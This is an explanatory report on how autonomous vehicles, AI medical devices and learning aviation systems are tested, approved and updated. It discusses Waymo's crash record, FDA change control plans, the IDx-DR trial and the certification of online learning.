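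The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, install the new version on a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Suppose the board is unsure whether a version will cause 0.02 or 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. With a cap of one million miles, the expected number of serious crashes is at most 0.2. But even at the higher rate, the fleet would have an 82 per cent chance of finishing without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence for the lower rate. The company therefore has to learn mainly from more frequent events, such as minor collisions and near misses.

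Waymo does not publish all of its numerical targets, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. It also has no fixed rule for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a release in the past, but that no criterion takes priority over the rest. This flexibility helps when the evidence is of many kinds, but it also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to explain away a poor result.

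### How other developers decide that testing is sufficient

Waymo's reliance on judgement seems to be normal in the industry. For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The practitioners had two to twelve years of experience with automated driving.

None of the practitioners described a single criterion for deciding whether they had tested enough. They used requirements, collision and success rates, scenario coverage, certification tests and comparisons with human drivers. Two also relied on engineering experience when it was unclear whether testing was sufficient, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested. One company released its system in phases with mileage targets. Another practitioner described collecting road data until the car consistently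 behaved as expected, but found it hard to say how many miles that should take.

The interviewees had practical solutions to many technical problems, such as adding recorded traffic to their scenario collections. But they reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough" or to argue that a learned system met that definition. Several doubted whether their evidence applied to the finished car. One explained that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. EASA's second round of verification addresses the same problem.

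The study drew on nine people, too few to represent an industry. The team recruited seven of them through existing contacts, none worked in the United States, and nobody checked their accounts against company records. The study is better evidence that these difficulties exist than of how common they are.

### A driving test by outsiders

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, propose a two-part method for independent testers to assess the whole car without access to its software.

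The first test resembles a human driving test. For each skill, such as responding to a car that cuts in, the testers vary the starting distance and relative speed. They use recorded traffic to find realistic combinations and grade these by how hard the car must brake. They leave out trivial cases and ones where a crash is unavoidable, and choose more of the difficult cases than the easy ones. The car runs each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

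The second part simulates whole trips through traffic. The simulated drivers make human mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring car. To avoid simulating billions of miles of uneventful driving, the program makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, then uses importance weighting to correct the crash rate.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), published in October, the team applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It passed six of 14 skills. These were some of the results:

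| Skill | Different cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to an oncoming car in the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 79% |

In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The tests also revealed that it stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and its developers then corrected the problem.

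The method clearly detects a system that is far from ready, but it is less certain whether it could approve a good one. If the 108 runs from the 36 cut-in cases were independent random samples from real traffic, passing them all would show only that the failure rate was below about 3 per cent. The team claims more because it assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, but a neural network may not be that consistent.

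The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but the team had adjusted the simulated mistakes to match crash statistics. The close match therefore does not show that the simulation would predict the crash rate of an automated car.

Liu and colleagues also tested two cars on a track. A Tesla with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software passed the tests for both skills they tried. These trials showed that the tests work with real vehicles, but two skills are far too few to assess the Tesla.

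### Who authorises the vehicle

The legal systems differ mainly in how much an authority must accept before the car enters service.

| System | Decision before service | Standard for driving | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer certifies the vehicle; states control its operation | No national standard | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | A national authority approves the vehicle type | Safety case, tests and a safety management system | Adopted; due to take effect in January 2027 |
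| European Union | A national authority approves the type; member states control services | Human driving in the same operating domain | In force since 2022 |
| Great Britain | The government authorises the vehicle | A careful and competent human driver | Act passed in 2024; full system planned for 2027 |

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not the ability to drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report crashes. States decide whether and how automated vehicles may operate, and some require much less than California does.

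The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It put the same rules into two agreements. Countries in the first agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News quoted an official who expected the rules under this agreement to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it, and any of them that adopts the second text, Global Technical Regulation 26, must do so through its own rulemaking.

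GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of that second text, lists what a manufacturer must provide: a safety management system; virtual, track and road tests; a safety case; and monitoring after release. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. Approval therefore depends heavily on how critically each authority reads the safety case, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer could be tempted to apply to the least demanding authority. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

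The European Union has had its own type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The EU initially limited manufacturers to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, a legal cap on exposure. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both the EU rules and an earlier UN regulation use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. The review criticises both for leaving it unclear how to handle concerns that accident statistics do not capture.

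Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to drive more safely than the average human driver, an average that includes crashes by drunk and distracted people. Under the act, a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to allow small pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

### Approval of software updates

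In the United States, a company can usually install new driving software without asking a regulator first. California requires a new approval for major changes, such as driving in a new area, but does not examine every routine software update.

NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are released. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle, and both cars mispredicted its path. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet by mid-January and filed a recall in February. Remote updates can fix a fault in weeks, but until then every car with the same software can make the same mistake.

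Under type approval, more of the checking happens before release. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. If an update affects a function the authority approved, the manufacturer must return to the authority before installing it. This rule works well for a new map display or a change to the braking controller. Retraining is harder to classify because it can change the car's behaviour in any situation. Examining every retrained model in full would delay useful corrections, so the authority will probably have to rely on the manufacturer's process for most retrained models.

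### A company sent back a stage

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misidentified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It found the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so it was back at the supervised stage. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

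Few developers would have thought to test what a car does after another vehicle throws a pedestrian under it. The gap in testing was discovered when a person was seriously harmed on the road. The case also shows that a regulator can quickly reverse a stage of release only if the company fully reports what happened.

### What the crash record can settle

Waymo's fleet has now driven enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. In 2025, its researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The table gives the approximate number of crashes implied by Waymo's published rates.

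| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures. The human baseline comes from police reports in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. For the injury figure, Waymo also adds an estimate of the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that addition, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

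Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in an independent study that used a different method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's record over about 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, with that of human drivers.

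| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 68% lower | 60 to 75% lower |
| Crashes with non-fatal injuries | 14 | 81% lower | 68 to 89% lower |
| Waymo car hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Crashes with cyclists | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, so the true change could be a large improvement or a large deterioration. In Waymo's longer record, its vehicles had nine injury crashes with cyclists, 86 per cent fewer than the 65 expected of human drivers.

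Both comparisons are with the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a separate crash rate for them. But if such drivers had half as many serious crashes as average, Waymo's three serious crashes would still be about 90 per cent fewer than theirs. Newer cars explain little of the difference either. In an insurance study over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Injuries are lower partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's reportable crashes had nobody inside.

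The data are therefore conclusive for injuries of any severity, airbag deployments and serious injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, but not for deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The human drivers in the institute's study were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about six. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time by chance, so even two would not quite meet the usual standard of evidence.

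The record also combines many software versions. At Waymo's average rate, a version that drove 10 million miles would be expected to have 0.1 serious crashes, so it could be several times worse than its predecessor and still have none. The record is good evidence that Waymo's release process has worked so far, but weaker evidence that the next version will be safe.

The record also does not apply to other companies. Most of them publish little or no mileage, so researchers can compare only their mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless vehicles. That mix does not show how often crashes happen, because a company's vehicles may have a small share of their crashes at intersections and still crash often.

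### Is staged release a test on the public?

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to take part in a test. They bear some of the risk while the developer gains the data and the revenue. Medical researchers normally need the consent of the people they experiment on.

Developers can reply that every new driver also learns on public roads, and that no closed test reproduces the variety of real streets. Staging also keeps the risk small. Human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars had been ten times as dangerous in 2020, they would have been expected to have only 0.07 serious crashes in their 74,000 driverless miles. A system as poor as Autoware was in the Michigan simulation would have had more than 200 crashes over that distance, so the company would have noticed within days.

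This reply is more convincing about exposure than about evidence. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 93 per cent chance of completing that first year without a serious crash. A small stage can reveal frequent problems, but evidence that severe crashes will be rare has to come mostly from earlier tests. Releasing a car without that evidence would put other people's lives at risk, even if the risk was small.

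Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. This argument for early release is strong for a system that already has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It does not justify early release by a new company whose cars may be more dangerous than human drivers, and it is weaker for Waymo in a city with heavy snow, because Waymo's record does not cover those conditions.

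Regulators could make staged release fairer by setting mileage caps themselves and raising them only when the results justify it. They would need to know how far each fleet has driven. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues recommend that the agency require monthly mileage figures for each location. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a fleet has had few crashes because it is safe or because it has driven very little.

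## How do medical regulators approve a model and its later updates?

The maker of a moderate- or high-risk medical device normally needs a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring them after release. Many of them read scans or photographs. These devices generally contain frozen models, so a maker that retrains one has to find out whether the original authorisation still covers it.

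Evidence for such a device builds up in stages. In analytical validation, developers check, usually with stored data, that the software turns its inputs into correct outputs. In clinical validation, they check that the outputs match patients' true condition when the intended users operate the device. The FDA then reviews the evidence. After release, the maker must track complaints and injuries, and ideally also the device's accuracy.

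### Three routes to market

The route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale.

| Route | Devices | What the maker has to show | Is a prospective study needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate | Usually not |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Often |
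| Premarket approval (PMA) | Highest risk | The same assurance, with the fullest evidence | Normally |

In a prospective study, researchers fix the plan before enrolling patients. A retrospective study uses existing records or images, which is cheaper but makes it easier to end up with unusually clear cases. Eric Wu and colleagues found in 2021 that 126 of 130 AI devices, across all approval routes, had been evaluated only in retrospective studies. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) uses the FDA's public list of AI devices to confirm that most take the 510(k) route. The list does not record study designs, so it can't be used to calculate the exact share of devices on each route that had only retrospective studies.

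The route matters less once the FDA has set conditions for a type of device. When it grants a De Novo request, it usually also writes special controls, which later devices of the same type must meet even if they use the 510(k) route. Makers of software that checks retinal photographs for eye disease must test it clinically under the expected conditions of use and give a confidence interval for every measure of accuracy. The tests must also cover variation between users and between cameras. As a result, makers have often run prospective studies. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of a single product, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

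### A trial with a fixed pass mark

The first product of this type was IDx-DR. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness, and decides whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. No doctor has to look at the photographs. The FDA based its decision partly on a pivotal trial, the main study in an application. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes that trial.

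The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device clears. The company, IDx, agreed on the goals with the FDA before the trial. It hoped for a sensitivity of at least 85 per cent and a specificity of at least 82.5 per cent. To succeed, the trial only had to rule out both a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, each with no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of error.

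From these figures, the statisticians calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. A device that just met the goals would then have at least an 85 per cent chance of passing.

Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then photographed the participants' eyes. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three specialists graded those images without seeing the device's results.

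| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| People planned | 149 | 682 |
| People analysed | 198 | 621 |
| Correct answers | 173 | 556 |
| Estimate, with 95% interval | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%) |

The pass mark for sensitivity follows from the number of people with the disease. By the usual bell-curve approximation, the device had to detect at least

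0.75 + 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.81

or 161 of the 198. It detected 173 and passed. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the device exceeded the 85 per cent goal, which is true of the estimate. The interval extends down to 81.8 per cent, however, so the trial did not establish a true sensitivity above 85 per cent.

The trial's planned size and its conditions for success formed a stopping rule that, unlike a group sequential trial's, allowed no early looks at the results. IDx paid for the study and most of the authors had ties to the company, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results and images from IDx until the end. Too few people with the disease were enrolling, so midway through the trial a statistician who could not see the device's outputs switched recruitment towards patients with high blood sugar. The protocol had allowed for this change and prescribed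 a correction to the specificity.

The evidence is weaker where results are missing. Forty people had no complete grading from the specialists. If the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, still high enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. The device could not get a good enough picture of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic that referred those 33 to a specialist would not miss the ten, but one that sent them home would find only 173 of 208 people with the disease, or 83 per cent.

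The trial also shows why analytical validation is not enough. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of ten percentage points to less experienced photographers, a less selective group of patients and a stricter reference standard. For the laboratory data set, experts had graded the same flat photographs as the software, so they could miss swelling that only the more detailed images reveal.

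The FDA received the De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. The authorisation covers use of the device with one model of camera, in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. This operating domain closely matches the conditions of the trial.

### Updates without a plan

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A significant change normally requires a new 510(k) or a supplement to the premarket approval. How much new evidence the maker needs depends on the change.

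In 2021, the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with a new user interface and no new clinical data. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's record, shows that the maker relied on software tests and a study of whether untrained operators could take usable images. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new prospective study that the company ran at eight clinics in 2023 for a successor with a cheaper, handheld camera. The new camera takes one image of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina, so results from the old camera could not establish how well the successor works.

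A rival product, EyeArt, added a camera in the same way. Its maker supported the change with a prospective study of 171 people, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*. The FDA received the application in November 2022 and cleared it in June 2023, seven and a half months later. At that pace, a company that improves its model twice a year could spend much of its time waiting for clearance.

### What a change control plan contains

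To shorten this wait, a maker can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans. The agency issued its first final guidance two years later, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version dates from August 2025 and covers all three routes.

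A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. These may include retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether every customer will get the same version, and whether updates will install automatically. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

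The second part, the modification protocol, covers four things for every change:

- how the maker will collect data and keep the test set away from the developers;
- what it will retrain and what will trigger the retraining;
- how it will test the result, including the statistical method and acceptance criteria;
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The maker compares the device with and without each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Two changes that are harmless alone could cause problems together, for instance if one made the software less sensitive to faint marks and the other allowed blurrier pictures.

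The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the latest version. If updates were compared only with their immediate predecessors, and each could be up to five percentage points worse, four updates could reduce sensitivity from 87 to 67 per cent without failing a test. Similarly, the law requires a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan.

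### An update for a new camera

Suppose the maker of a retinal screening device wants to retrain it on images from a second camera. The description of modifications allows any colour camera that captures at least the same area of the retina at the same resolution. In a similar FDA example, software for skin lesions may add smartphones that meet a minimum specification. Adding a heat-sensing camera would require a new application, as would a version for patients to use without a doctor.

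The protocol requires a test on 400 people with the disease and 600 without it, from clinics that supplied no training images. Staff photograph everyone with both cameras. The original device analyzes the old camera's images, and the updated device analyzes both sets. Specialists determine who has the disease.

The update may be released only if the company can rule out a loss of five percentage points or more in each comparison. If the updated device gets g people right whom the original got wrong, and gets l people wrong whom the original got right, then among n people the lower 95 per cent limit for the change is approximately

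(g − l)/n − 1.96 × √[g + l − (g − l)²/n] / n

Here are two possible updates, with changes in percentage points and the lower limit in brackets:

| Comparison with the original device | Must stay above | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new camera | −5 | −1.0 (−3.2) | −3.0 (−5.8) |
| Specificity, new camera | −5 | +0.5 (−1.2) | +2.0 (0.0) |
| Sensitivity, old camera | −5 | +0.5 (−1.2) | −0.8 (−2.6) |

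Update A passes. With the new camera, it finds 8 people the original missed and misses 12 the original found. The maker can release the update, change the labelling and record the results without asking the FDA again.

Update B finds 10 and misses 22, which blocks its release. It still detects 84 per cent of people with the disease, far above the 75 per cent that IDx-DR had to rule out, and it refers fewer healthy people. Neither fact helps, because the plan does not allow a gain in specificity to pay for a loss of sensitivity. (A real plan would need a specificity test for the old camera as well, and separate results for groups of patients in whom the disease may look different.)

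If a planned change fails its test, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged camera at one clinic. This exception is reasonable, but it gives a company in a hurry a strong incentive to find such a cause. If the company retrains the model instead, it should test the new version on new patients, because its developers have learned from the old ones. The FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning from it, but sets no limit on reuse.

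Releasing update B anyway would break the law. The FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order. The company could instead submit the update as a new application. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

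With the plan, the maker can skip a review but very little of the testing. Among the IDx-DR participants whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar, about 19 per cent had the disease. At that rate, finding 400 people with the disease would take about 2,000 screenings. To test each update on fresh data, the maker would have to repeat much of this screening.

### A real update and its weak points

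Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has had such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2 with the version the FDA had authorised. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the old model if these are missing.

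The plan required version 2 to meet the original goals of sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. The results also had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more on either measure. Among 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Both gains could be due to chance, but the results clearly ruled out a drop that large.

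That condition was lenient, because a true loss of just under ten points would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detected. The company also tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. None of them were in the training data, and pairing the results makes the comparison more precise, but a reused test set provides weaker evidence than a new group of patients would. Several of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer.

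### Few devices have a plan

Most makers still do not use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. The public documents for 72 per cent of these plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

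Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are unclear. The figure is probably low partly because many of these applications were under way before the guidance became final. Some makers may also have no update in mind that they could describe precisely enough. As recently as July 2026, the FDA cleared another retinal screening system, iPredict-DR, without a plan.

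### Planned changes in the European Union

European manufacturers face two sets of rules. Under one, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), an independent organisation called a notified body assesses most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A significant change can require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to leave a model unchanged.

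The second set, the AI Act, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, except for changes that the provider settled in advance and documented for the first assessment. This exception is similar to the American plan but far less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the MDR. Retraining for a new camera could therefore be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under the MDR.

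The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt rules on where it will limit the Act's duties because medical law already gives equal protection.

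The Commission proposed in December 2025 to add change control plans to the MDR itself, and the proposal was still going through the legislature in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but expect them to help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. A model that keeps learning in use would need something broader.

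### What happens after release

Reviews of authorised devices find that the public evidence is often limited. IntuitionLabs, a software company that follows FDA decisions, summarises a study of 691 devices that found randomised trials cited for only 1.6 per cent and patient health outcomes reported for fewer than 1 per cent. It also describes a 2025 analysis of 1,016 authorisations, which found that many submissions gave few details of the training data or the type of algorithm.

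The lack of randomised trials matters less than the lack of data on health outcomes. Researchers can measure a diagnostic device's accuracy without randomisation by comparing its answers with a reliable diagnosis, and the IDx-DR trial was not randomised either. But an accurate result helps patients only if it leads to better treatment. Public summaries may also leave out evidence that the FDA saw, though doctors choosing a device cannot see that evidence either.

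In the study of 691 devices, makers recalled 5.8 per cent, or about 40, mostly because of software defects. About 5 per cent of devices had a reported adverse event. These low figures may understate failures, because failures can be hard to notice. When a screening device misses a disease, the patient goes home with a negative result. The harm may not appear for years, and even then nobody may connect it with the device.

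A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to detect. New cameras, different patients and changes in medical practice can make a frozen model less accurate. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this decline, because it is not a reportable event. Few published studies measure how the accuracy of authorised devices changes over the years. The best-known warning comes from outside the FDA's system. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed the condition. The study found poor performance in a new setting, not a decline over time, but the hospital would not have known about the problem without it.

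A maker could measure such losses by having specialists re-examine a random sample of patients, including those whom the device cleared. Suppose sensitivity has fallen from 87 to 82 per cent. The specialists would need to re-examine about 1,600 patients, including about 310 with the disease, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A clinic that screens 1,000 patients a year would need more than a year and a half to see that many. The maker could detect the fall much sooner by combining results from many clinics.

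The FDA encourages this kind of monitoring. It asks makers with a change control plan how they will track real-world performance and whether they can return to an earlier version. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also covers plans to detect changes in the data, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Neither the questions nor the draft guidance imposes a general duty to measure accuracy in use.

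### Is early access worth the risk?

Critics can argue that the FDA lets companies sell devices after testing them on old images and comparing them with an earlier product, then relies on a reporting system that misses the most likely kind of failure. Defenders can reply that patients also suffer while a useful device waits for approval.

There is a strong case for approving an imperfect device to detect diabetic retinopathy. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases. Take 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 190 have the disease. If half of them see a specialist who detects 73 per cent of cases, about 69 learn that they need treatment. A device that examined everyone in their ordinary clinic and detected 87 per cent of cases would find about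 165. The trial had to show that the device detected more than 75 per cent of cases, and even at that rate it would find about 143.

Freyer and colleagues report that manufacturers have postponed or cancelled products because of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and the European Commission concluded that the rules limit patients' access to new technology. But they warn that the Commission's proposal to accept more non-clinical evidence could leave too little proof for riskier devices.

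For a screening device that reaches people who would otherwise have no examination, early access seems better than delay, especially if they are screened again a year later. Early access is much harder to defend for software that replaces a competent specialist or whose mistakes cause immediate harm. The case for it also depends on surveillance that can find missed cases, which few makers currently have to provide. The FDA could make early authorisation conditional on specialists re-examining a random sample of cleared patients every year, and require the maker to withdraw the model if its sensitivity falls by a preset amount.

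## Can a system that keeps learning in service be certified?

A device maker with an approved change control plan can skip a regulatory review, but it still finishes and tests each version before releasing it. A component that learns in service keeps changing its own parameters, so there may never be a finished version to test.

### Three ways to handle change

| Case | When the parameters change | What an authority can examine |
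|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Never in service | The one version in use |
| Model retrained offline | Between releases | Each release, before installation |
| Model that learns in service | During operation | The first version and the rule that changes it |

The FAA calls the first two cases "learned AI" and the third "learning AI". It avoids the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think "online" means connected to the internet. EASA uses both terms, and defines online learning as continuously updating a model's parameters with data from operation.

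A designer of learned AI may record data in flight and use it to train a better model, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often the designer can release one. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of learning AI, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. Its roadmap suggests building safety checks into the learning process or the operating environment but doesn't describe how. In July 2024, the agency expected this work to stay at its earliest stage for more than three years.

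EASA's second concept paper covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. In a statement about its 2025 rule proposal, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. The draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also excludes such learning.

EASA's newest draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning. This kind of training can stop before approval, so its addition does not mean that systems may learn in service. Engineers could train a network on millions of simulated flights, freeze it and submit it like any other model. EASA's announcement of the draft (2026) did not mention online learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists planned extensions to the rule proposal, including reinforcement learning and generative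 AI, but not online learning.

A model can also change its behaviour without changing its parameters. Suppose the runway warning keeps a list of places where it has raised false alarms and becomes less sensitive there. Its weights are frozen, so it falls outside EASA's definition of online learning, but after a year it may respond differently to the same image. An authority would have good reason to treat updates to this list as learning in service.

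### Does the evidence lapse when the model changes?

The case against certification is a short argument:

1. Test results are evidence about the version that engineers tested.
2. Learning in service produces versions that nobody has tested.
3. After the first change, therefore, the test results are no longer evidence about the system in use.

The first premise is too strict if it means that an old result has no value for a slightly different version. An assessor may be confident that a single change did no harm, but that confidence falls as changes accumulate. If each update has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing no harm, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 updates all do no harm is about 37 per cent.

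Engineers could also define the tested version as the whole learning system, treating the weights as stored data, because the rule that updates the weights is an ordinary program that never changes. Each test would then be a whole history of learning. To support a claim that no more than one aircraft in 1,000 will reach a dangerous state through learning during its first year, the zero-failure formula would require 3,000 copies to each learn through a simulated year without reaching such a state. At 1,500 landings a year, that is 4.5 million simulated landings, which is feasible. Making the simulation realistic is the difficult part, because it would have to reproduce a year of weather, ageing sensors and crews who respond to the system's warnings.

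The second premise fails for systems that only choose between tested settings. Conventional autopilots, for example, have long looked up their settings for each speed and altitude in a fixed table, and engineers can check the whole table in advance. The premise also fails if every new version is tested before use.

A proof that covers every version the update rule can produce could replace separate tests of each version for the property it establishes, as long as its assumptions hold in flight. Adaptive flight control, which adjusts itself to changes in how an aircraft responds, best shows how far this approach works.

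### Two adaptive aircraft

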